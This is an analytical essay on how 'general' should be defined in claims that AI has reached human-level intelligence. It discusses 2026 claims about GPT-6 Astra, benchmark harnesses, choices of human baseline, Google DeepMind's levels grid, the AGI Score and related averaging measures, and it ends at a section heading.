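# What "general" must mean in claims that AI is close to human-level intelligence

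## The claim that AI is close to human-level, and its parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability at or above a human standard. Definitions differ on what "general" covers and which people set the standard. These differences had few consequences while AGI was a distant research goal, but in September 2026 two prominent executives used the term about a product that people could buy.

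OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in an interview just before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents test scores and demonstrations but doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

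Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia supplied the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang could still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to want evidence from him, and he gave none. In March he had at least accepted a test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, and Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). The September post did not mention that test, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI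 is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, soon replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. That may be slightly too strong for Brockman, since The Next Web takes him to have meant systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has used before.

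The phrase doesn't help much, though. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and under what conditions, with what tools and memory. In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

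Johnson's questions are a good guide to what is missing from the claim "this system is close to human-level general intelligence." Anyone who makes it has to specify which system they mean, how to measure the distance, which people they are comparing it with, and what the intelligence is general over.

### Which system

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces an output. The harness, the software around the model during a test, determines what the model sees, what it remembers from earlier steps and which tools it may use. It can affect a score as much as the model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% in a plain harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

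ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. The model wrote maze solvers, search programs and small software libraries for particular games. The human players in ARC Prize's own tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. Whether such results are evidence for a claim about human-level AI depends on the claim. A business that wants a job done has no reason to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools, but a researcher comparing the model's reasoning with a person's does, because the person worked entirely in their head.

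Scores also depend on the settings used. OpenAI publishes the best score each model reached at any level of effort. It ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer interface, where it says they may behave slightly differently than in ChatGPT.

People can also easily credit one system with another's work. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore strong evidence about what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence of Astra's own ability to make discoveries.

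### How to measure the distance

Judging whether AI is "close" to human-level intelligence requires a scale. The usual scale is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems scored by the share a system solves, and Astra solved 97.6%.

A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks that a tester reports together as evidence of broad ability. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of one such suite into a single number. OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model, but its own table lists Astra at 61.2 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra leads by almost ten points. Since the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two models, it can also change how far either one seems to be from a person.

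A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. This has happened to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Astra by less than one point on it, so on that benchmark alone the two look about equal. But they are nearly 39 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works through a computer's command line.

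Closeness to human level can also be measured by time, not only by the share of tasks completed. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. The score rose modestly, while the time per task fell by almost half.

Supervision is harder to measure. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." A pass/fail benchmark would count this as a pass and leave out the supervision. Halperin would instead look for AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which should rise by about one percentage point for every extra percentage point of growth that AI brings. But real interest rates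 reflect what investors expect, and investors could overestimate or underestimate the technology.

Some people mean "close" in years, but a benchmark score doesn't show that a system is close in this sense without an argument about the tasks it still fails. If a system fails 5% of a benchmark because of careless slips, the next version may fix them, but if nobody knows how to build the ability those tasks need, it may stay at 95% for a long time.

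### Which people

Kahn's main candidates for the human standard are the average person, the people with the highest IQs, and the best expert in each field. The group a tester picks is the reference group, and its test result is the baseline for the machine.

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually explicit human baseline. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and counted how many actions they needed on each level. The baseline is the median count among the players who finished the level. Because it excludes those who didn't finish, it is a somewhat higher standard than "the general public" suggests.

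Research groups choose quite different human standards. Kahn reports that a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety picked a "well-educated adult", while researchers at Google DeepMind want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The evaluation organisation METR asks for work "at an expert level" in *AGI*, its briefing on definitions. A system could plausibly meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

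A writer can also switch the group of people a machine is compared with and not notice. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks as a test of AGI, and Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Most educated adults laugh at the right moments and plenty could learn the game, but almost none could write the screenplay. Failing that item would show that a machine falls short of a handful of professionals, not that it falls short of an educated adult.

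### General over what

Generality is the range of tasks or situations a system can handle, which is separate from how well it handles any one of them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* illustrates the difference with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models, the programs behind early chatbots, were barely articulate, but they were general because a user could ask for a poem, a recipe or a summary and get some sort of attempt. Making a calculator multiply a thousand times faster would improve its skill at arithmetic without making it more general.

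Much of the disagreement over AGI is about how much skill the term requires, so people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that "We got AGI when we started to have language." In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had already arrived because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. For them, a wide range of abilities was enough. Agüera y Arcas complains that many others now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, which is a much higher standard.

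Range is easy to overstate, too. ELIZA, a chatbot written at MIT in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following fixed rules, and it fell back on lines like "Tell me more" when it had nothing better. It accepted remarks on any subject, and some users believed that it understood them. But a program can accept any input without being able to do anything useful with it.

### How the term narrowed

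The goal of building human-level AI is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but hardly anyone adopted it. In the wording that METR quotes, he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He was writing about international security, and his test was where such a machine could be used.

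People who had not read him came up with the term again a few years later. AI research had slumped in the 1990s, and Ben Goertzel, who wanted the field to aim higher, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In the early 2000s, Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and others were working on a book about systems that could deal with many kinds of problem. Machine learning programs at the time each handled one narrow task. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI" for the title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

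Goertzel's definition, as Kahn gives it, required a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The definition does not use human ability as a standard, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a computer that could do any task a person could, including physical ones such as making a cup of coffee or fixing a car. After robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks that a person could do at a computer. More recently, some have kept only the economically valuable tasks, similar to the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.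 Legg's own recent definition is an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". There are respectable reasons for leaving physical ability out of a definition of intelligence, but each narrowing also made AGI easier to reach without any improvement in the machines.

Researchers who consider only mental abilities now use "general" in three main senses. It can mean that a system is able to do most mental tasks people do. It can mean that a system has every main human mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and perception, with none far below the human standard. Or it can mean that a system learns new skills about as efficiently as people do, regardless of what it already knows.

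## General as able to do most mental tasks that people do

Google publicly defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", so "general" here means able to do most of the mental tasks that people do. To make this testable, someone has to specify a set of tasks, a human standard h(t) for each task t, and the share p of tasks on which a system must reach the standard. A system that scores s(t) on each task t is then general if s(t) ≥ h(t) on at least a share p of the tasks.

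Words like "most" set the proportion of tasks a system must be able to do, so they can change whether it counts as AGI. Suppose there are 200 tasks and a system reaches the human standard on 180 of them, or 90%. If "most" means more than half, the system is AGI. If the definition asks for "almost all" tasks, and that means 95%, the system is ten tasks short. If it asks for all of them, the system is 20 short. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets Google's wording beside a description from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who wrote that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance "at all tasks". The system in this example would be AGI by Google's wording but not by Suleyman's.

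"Any task a human can do" is stricter than it sounds, because it changes h(t) as well as p. A task counts even if only one living person can do it, so the phrase includes the abilities of every specialist and genius.

Whether a system can do "most" tasks also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If each of the twenty failures is split into ten smaller tasks that the system also fails, it passes 180 out of 380, or 47%, which isn't "most". A usable definition therefore also needs to weight the tasks, for instance by how often people do them.

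In 2022, Gary Marcus proposed a test of five tasks, with a pass mark of at least three, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The tasks were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning a proof in ordinary language into symbolic form. A good cook who follows films and novels would pass without knowing any programming or mathematics. A program could pass with only the novel, the code and the proof, though both it and the cook would fail if the pass mark were four.

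### Google DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, develops this meaning in more detail. It rates skill and range separately. There are six levels of skill and two categories of range, "narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "general" for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
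|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
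| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A "skilled adult" is someone who already has the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with the task, so a system is compared with translators on translation and with chemists on chemistry. This makes Level 2 harder to reach than the name "Competent" suggests. Hardly anyone matches the median practitioner in more than a few skilled activities, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any person.

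Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall, because a system's overall level is its level on most tasks. Those ratings are now out of date, most obviously in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

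The grid doesn't settle what share of tasks a system must pass. The main text requires the specified performance on "most" tasks. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Elsewhere they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, provided testers keep adding new tasks. The system that passed 180 tasks out of 200 has a majority, but it's unclear whether 90% is "very high". They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They propose no benchmark, so someone else would have to produce the test results that the grid classifies.

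The framework from Morris and colleagues may be most useful for showing how much existing definitions of AGI differ. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, Shane Legg's at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, three levels above Emerging.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accepted the separation of skill from range, but argued that range comes in degrees and needs more than two columns. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they define five grades:

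- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks
- G.3: several domains that draw on different mental abilities
- G.4: the majority of human mental domains
- G.5: all of them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Their scale improves on the Google DeepMind grid in two respects. It recognizes that driving combines different tasks, whereas the grid would put a fully self-driving car in the same narrow column as a Go program. Its top two grades also distinguish "most" from "all". But G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, so a lot of the progress since 2022 would fall within that one grade. The grades also depend on a list of domains and a standard for "mastery", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel supply neither.

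### The argument that AI already qualifies

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal Nature that large language models already have general intelligence. The argument of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, can be laid out in six premises and a conclusion:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. As a starting point, a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It needs range across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real skill within them.
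3. No individual is perfect or masters every domain. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence in different degrees, so a machine needn't be perfect or universal either.
4. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines on the same evidence.
5. Current models converse as people do and solve expert problems in many domains.
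6. The things they lack, such as goals of their own, a body or a child's ability to learn from few examples, are not necessary for general intelligence.
7. So "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too."

The evidence for the fifth premise falls into three tiers. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, lists basic literacy and adequate conversation as the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already passed a Turing test; judges took it for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues held that the best models met both of these tiers. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they did not rely on because few people make any. The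 Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's internal model produced seven months later is a candidate for that tier as well.

The second premise defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. Yet when critics point to human tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring them reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story raised this problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. If the standard is human, Chen and colleagues need a better reason to leave out an ability than that it is human. They could limit the claim to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, without losing much of the argument.

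In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar case about much weaker models. They counted five ways in which chatbots were general: their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and ability to take instructions. They gave special weight to the last. A user could explain that "equiantonyms" are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, ask for some, and get an attempt from a model that nobody had trained to do this. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the new models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers were better.

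Their set of tasks covered only information tasks that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and on which performance can be measured. Their standard for human-level performance was also low, since they admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. Marcus rejected the claim within about a week. Morris and colleagues agreed about the range of tasks but objected to the standard. They argued that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough at those tasks for its range to count.

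Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also made a concession that weakens the fourth premise of the later Nature argument. They noted that when a person passes a law exam, we assume the person can handle related questions and has the broad competence that people generally have. The same pass shows less about a model, because its developer may have tuned it to the exact types of question on the exam. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a teenager can also plan a trip or notice a misunderstanding, because those abilities go together in people. They may not go together in a language model, so the tester has to check them separately. Success on many hard tasks therefore does not by itself show success on "almost all" tasks.

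### Look-up tables, oracles and known mechanisms

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that no amount of good output could make the second premise true. He wrote in the comments on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, handle any task that a person does through a keyboard. The table would list a suitable reply to every possible input, and the machine would find that reply and print it. The machine would pass every test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that considering how a system produces its answers is reasonable and not a bias against machines. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes.

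Such a table couldn't exist. With 30 symbols, the number of possible 1,000-character messages has nearly 1,500 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80. Maudlin knows this but considers it irrelevant, because his argument is about what the word "intelligent" means. He is right, and his argument defeats a reply that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make to critics who care how a machine works. They hold that a test should be sufficient, and that someone should amend it if it isn't. But a large enough imaginary table would pass any amended test of limited length.

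The objection is weaker when good performance is treated only as evidence. A real model is far too small to store a reply to everything, so if it answers questions unlike any in its training, it must be working something out. How similar that process is to human thought remains open. The objection also doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know what a system can do. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by capabilities rather than by the process behind them, so a lookup table that did all the tasks would count. An employer, or a government worried about misuse, might well accept that definition.

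Another objection is that language models lack autonomy. Chen and colleagues grant that the models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and they think such a system would still be intelligent. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that Chen and colleagues simply assume otherwise in their oracle example.

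Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Chen and colleagues some support. They score autonomy separately from generality, and they rate AlphaGo as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but much less general. But the task-based definition allows a simpler way to handle Conner's point, by looking at the tasks. Running a laboratory for a year, or noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned, is mental work that people do, and an oracle that waits for questions can't do it. If such work makes up more than a small fraction of the tasks, the oracle can't do "almost all" of them, though it might still do "most".

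Nature later published replies, two of which concern how the models work. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to comparing people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci argues that this explains their behaviour without intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

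That is probably too much to ask, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Under the same rule, humans would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Next-token prediction" also describes what a model is trained to do, but gives little information about the methods it has learned for doing it. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Still, Vannacci and Maudlin are right that knowing a system's origin can change what we can infer from its answers. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), the other reply, warns that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching. This concern is serious when the test questions resemble the training data, but less so when they are new.

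### Which people set the standard

The discussion so far has taken h(t), the human standard, as given. Fletcher and Khan point out that, besides the average person and the best expert, the companies' definitions could refer to a person picked at random, and some discussions seem to compare one machine with the whole of humanity.

The choice can matter more than the machine's score. The invented figures below compare a system that gets 70% on a test of reading contracts with various people who took the same test.

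| Reference group | Group's score | The system's 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 40% | Above human level |
| Well-educated adult | 55% | Above human level |
| Median practising lawyer | 70% | At human level |
| Best contract specialist | 90% | Below human level |
| All specialists pooled, taking the best answer to each question | 98% | Below human level |

A headline could truthfully report any of the three verdicts. In Google DeepMind's grid, the system would be Competent at this task, because the grid compares it with skilled adults, who here are the lawyers. The pooled standard differs from the others because even the best specialist fails it. The verdict also depends on the test conditions. If the lawyers could search a legal database, their median might rise to 80%, and the system would drop below human level even though its own score hadn't changed. Morris and colleagues leave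 open whether people should have such tools, and suggest that the answer depends on what people would normally use for the task.

Some definitions of AGI set the bar where most people, or all of them, would fail. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists one that requires an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Critics find such definitions absurd because people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a test that people fail must be measuring something else. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and Agüera y Arcas makes a similar complaint. If writers use "human-level" to mean "genius-level" without saying so, the public may think that machines are far from human-level when they have already overtaken most people.

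Those who favor a high bar argue that AGI became an important idea because of what it might do to the world. A few very able people produce a disproportionate share of new science and technology, so a machine with average abilities wouldn't have the same effects. A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) writes that someone "could reasonably set the bar" at peak human intelligence. Another commenter thinks that Chen and colleagues judge machines too leniently, because a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and a person with the same resources might do at least as well. Employers also have a reason to set the bar high. They can hire a lawyer, so they don't compare an AI legal assistant with the average adult.

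Ordinary people are the better standard for a claim only that a machine has the kind of general ability people have, because they have general intelligence without being geniuses. A claim about replacing professions or speeding up science needs the higher standard of skilled workers or the best experts. Many claims about AGI go wrong because the system has met only the lower standard, while the claimed consequences depend on the higher one.

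*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" is not a definition. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine scores, and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. The paper also argues that even an agreed human baseline wouldn't amount to generality, because human abilities are adapted to a narrow set of circumstances. People find conversation easy and large-scale arithmetic very hard, and they would look much less general on a different mix of tasks.

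Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a stated family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a performance measure and a resource budget. One of his measures is the score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction δ of tasks drawn from the distribution, so 1 − δ corresponds to the required share p. He concludes that no system is an AGI independently of a task distribution, and that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as one.

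For the share-based definition, the second conclusion matters only near the threshold. If a system passes tasks with 90.5% of the weight and needs 90%, moving one percentage point of weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails lowers its score to 89.5%, and it no longer counts as AGI. A system that passes 99% would still qualify after the same change. The first conclusion applies at any score, but it still allows sound claims about human-level performance. Majumdar says that unqualified claims of AGI are undefined, not false. A tester can make them definite by naming the people, the tasks and the conditions, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3.

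## General as having every main human mental ability

There is no agreed list of all the mental tasks people do, so a count of tasks depends on who wrote the list. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began testing people, because no exam could sample everything a person might have to do in life. They looked instead for a smaller number of abilities that people use in many different tasks. On this approach, an AI system is general if it has every main human mental ability and none of them is far below the human standard.

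A system can do well on a list of tasks and badly on a test of abilities. For example, a system that forgets everything at the end of each session might pass 190 of 200 ten-minute tasks, because hardly any of them would depend on what happened the day before. It would fail a separate test of memory that asked about the previous day.

### Where the list of abilities comes from

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the dominant classification of human mental abilities. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what many test scores have in common.

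Researchers give many different tests to a large group of people and measure how strongly each pair of scores is correlated. People with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, for instance, but vocabulary is a worse guide to how quickly someone can find a shape in a picture. Factor analysis accounts for these patterns with a few hidden quantities, called factors. It treats a person's score on test j as a weighted sum of the factors f, plus a remainder u that is specific to the test:

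x_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + u_j

The weight λ, called a loading, is how strongly a factor affects the test. If two tests share a single factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a standard scale, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. They then name each factor, for example "visual processing", based on their own interpretation of which tests load heavily on it.

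The factors also correlate with each other, so researchers can repeat the analysis on them to find higher levels. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes three levels in CHC theory. The bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, and the middle level has broad ones such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The top level is a single factor for general intelligence, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this structure.

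### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to design a test for machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

The test covers ten broad abilities worth 10% each. The total is the AGI Score, and only 100% counts as AGI. Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two. Planning and adaptation are worth one each. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from hearing "right" or "wrong" after each card. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction,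 theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
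| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of the sound tasks, most of the visual ones |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All the points for not making up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
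| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't set fixed questions. A person grades the system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and graders can reword questions to check for that. However, two graders may reach different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They expect people to publish their own estimates and judge whether other people's are reasonable.

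The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and one requires calculus. Most graduates would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas. Their table of scores includes two models and no people, so it's unclear what a typical well-educated adult would score. If that adult would score 85%, GPT-5's 57% would be about two-thirds of the adult's score.

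In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model. GPT-6 Astra would presumably do better, at least on reasoning, since it did very well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Toby Walsh described the games to Information Age as a test of "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", but added that they leave out many other aspects of AGI. The AGI Society likewise found that testers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed, so its strong results elsewhere don't show how it would do on those.

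### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The AGI Score is an ordinary average, so a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. Fourati objects that an average hides how human abilities depend on each other. Someone with almost no working memory, for example, will struggle to reason however much they know.

Fourati's alternative starts from the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. If s_1 to s_10 are the ability scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then

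M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

A lower p gives more weight to the weakest abilities. GPT-5's profile from the table gives these results:

- **p = 1, the arithmetic mean.** The scores add up to 5.7, and dividing by ten gives 57%.
- **p = 0.5.** The square roots of the scores average about 0.70, and squaring that gives 49%.
- **p = 0, the geometric mean.** The formula doesn't work at exactly zero, but its limit is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. One score is 0, so the product is 0 and the mean is 0%.

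At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati didn't want to pick one exponent, and took the average over the whole range from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, for p from −1 to 1

"AUC" stands for area under the curve. On this coherence measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

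Negative powers of zero don't exist, so Fourati replaces any score of zero with one in a million. The choice of replacement value affects the result, although the value is supposed to be too small to matter. Using one in a thousand instead would raise the geometric mean of the profile above to about 31%. Fourati also started with slightly different scores for GPT-5, which average 58%, and therefore reports 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% for the geometric mean.

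The stricter averages are also very sensitive to the grader. If a grader had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for long-term storage instead of zero, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%. That jump may be fair if the point reflects a real ability to remember, since having a little memory is very different from having none, but it's less reassuring if the point depends on one person's judgement about a handful of tasks.

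Fourati compared the measure with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support for the measure, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

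A system scores 100% on any of these averages only if it scores 100% on every ability, so the choice of average affects only how far an incomplete system appears to be from AGI. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term storage would score 90% on the arithmetic mean and a little under 40% on the coherence measure. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the same example and say that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" despite its high total, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also concede that equal weights are only one option. If long-term storage were worth 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's arithmetic score would be 44%.

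Neither kind of average measures how difficult the missing points are to gain. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up to the definition, sorts the advances that might fill the gaps into three sizes: routine engineering, breakthroughs like the first reasoning models of 2024, and changes as large as the one that produced modern language models. A system missing ten points that need only routine engineering could therefore be closer to meeting the definition than a system missing one point that needs a change of the largest size.

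### Workarounds and the illusion of generality

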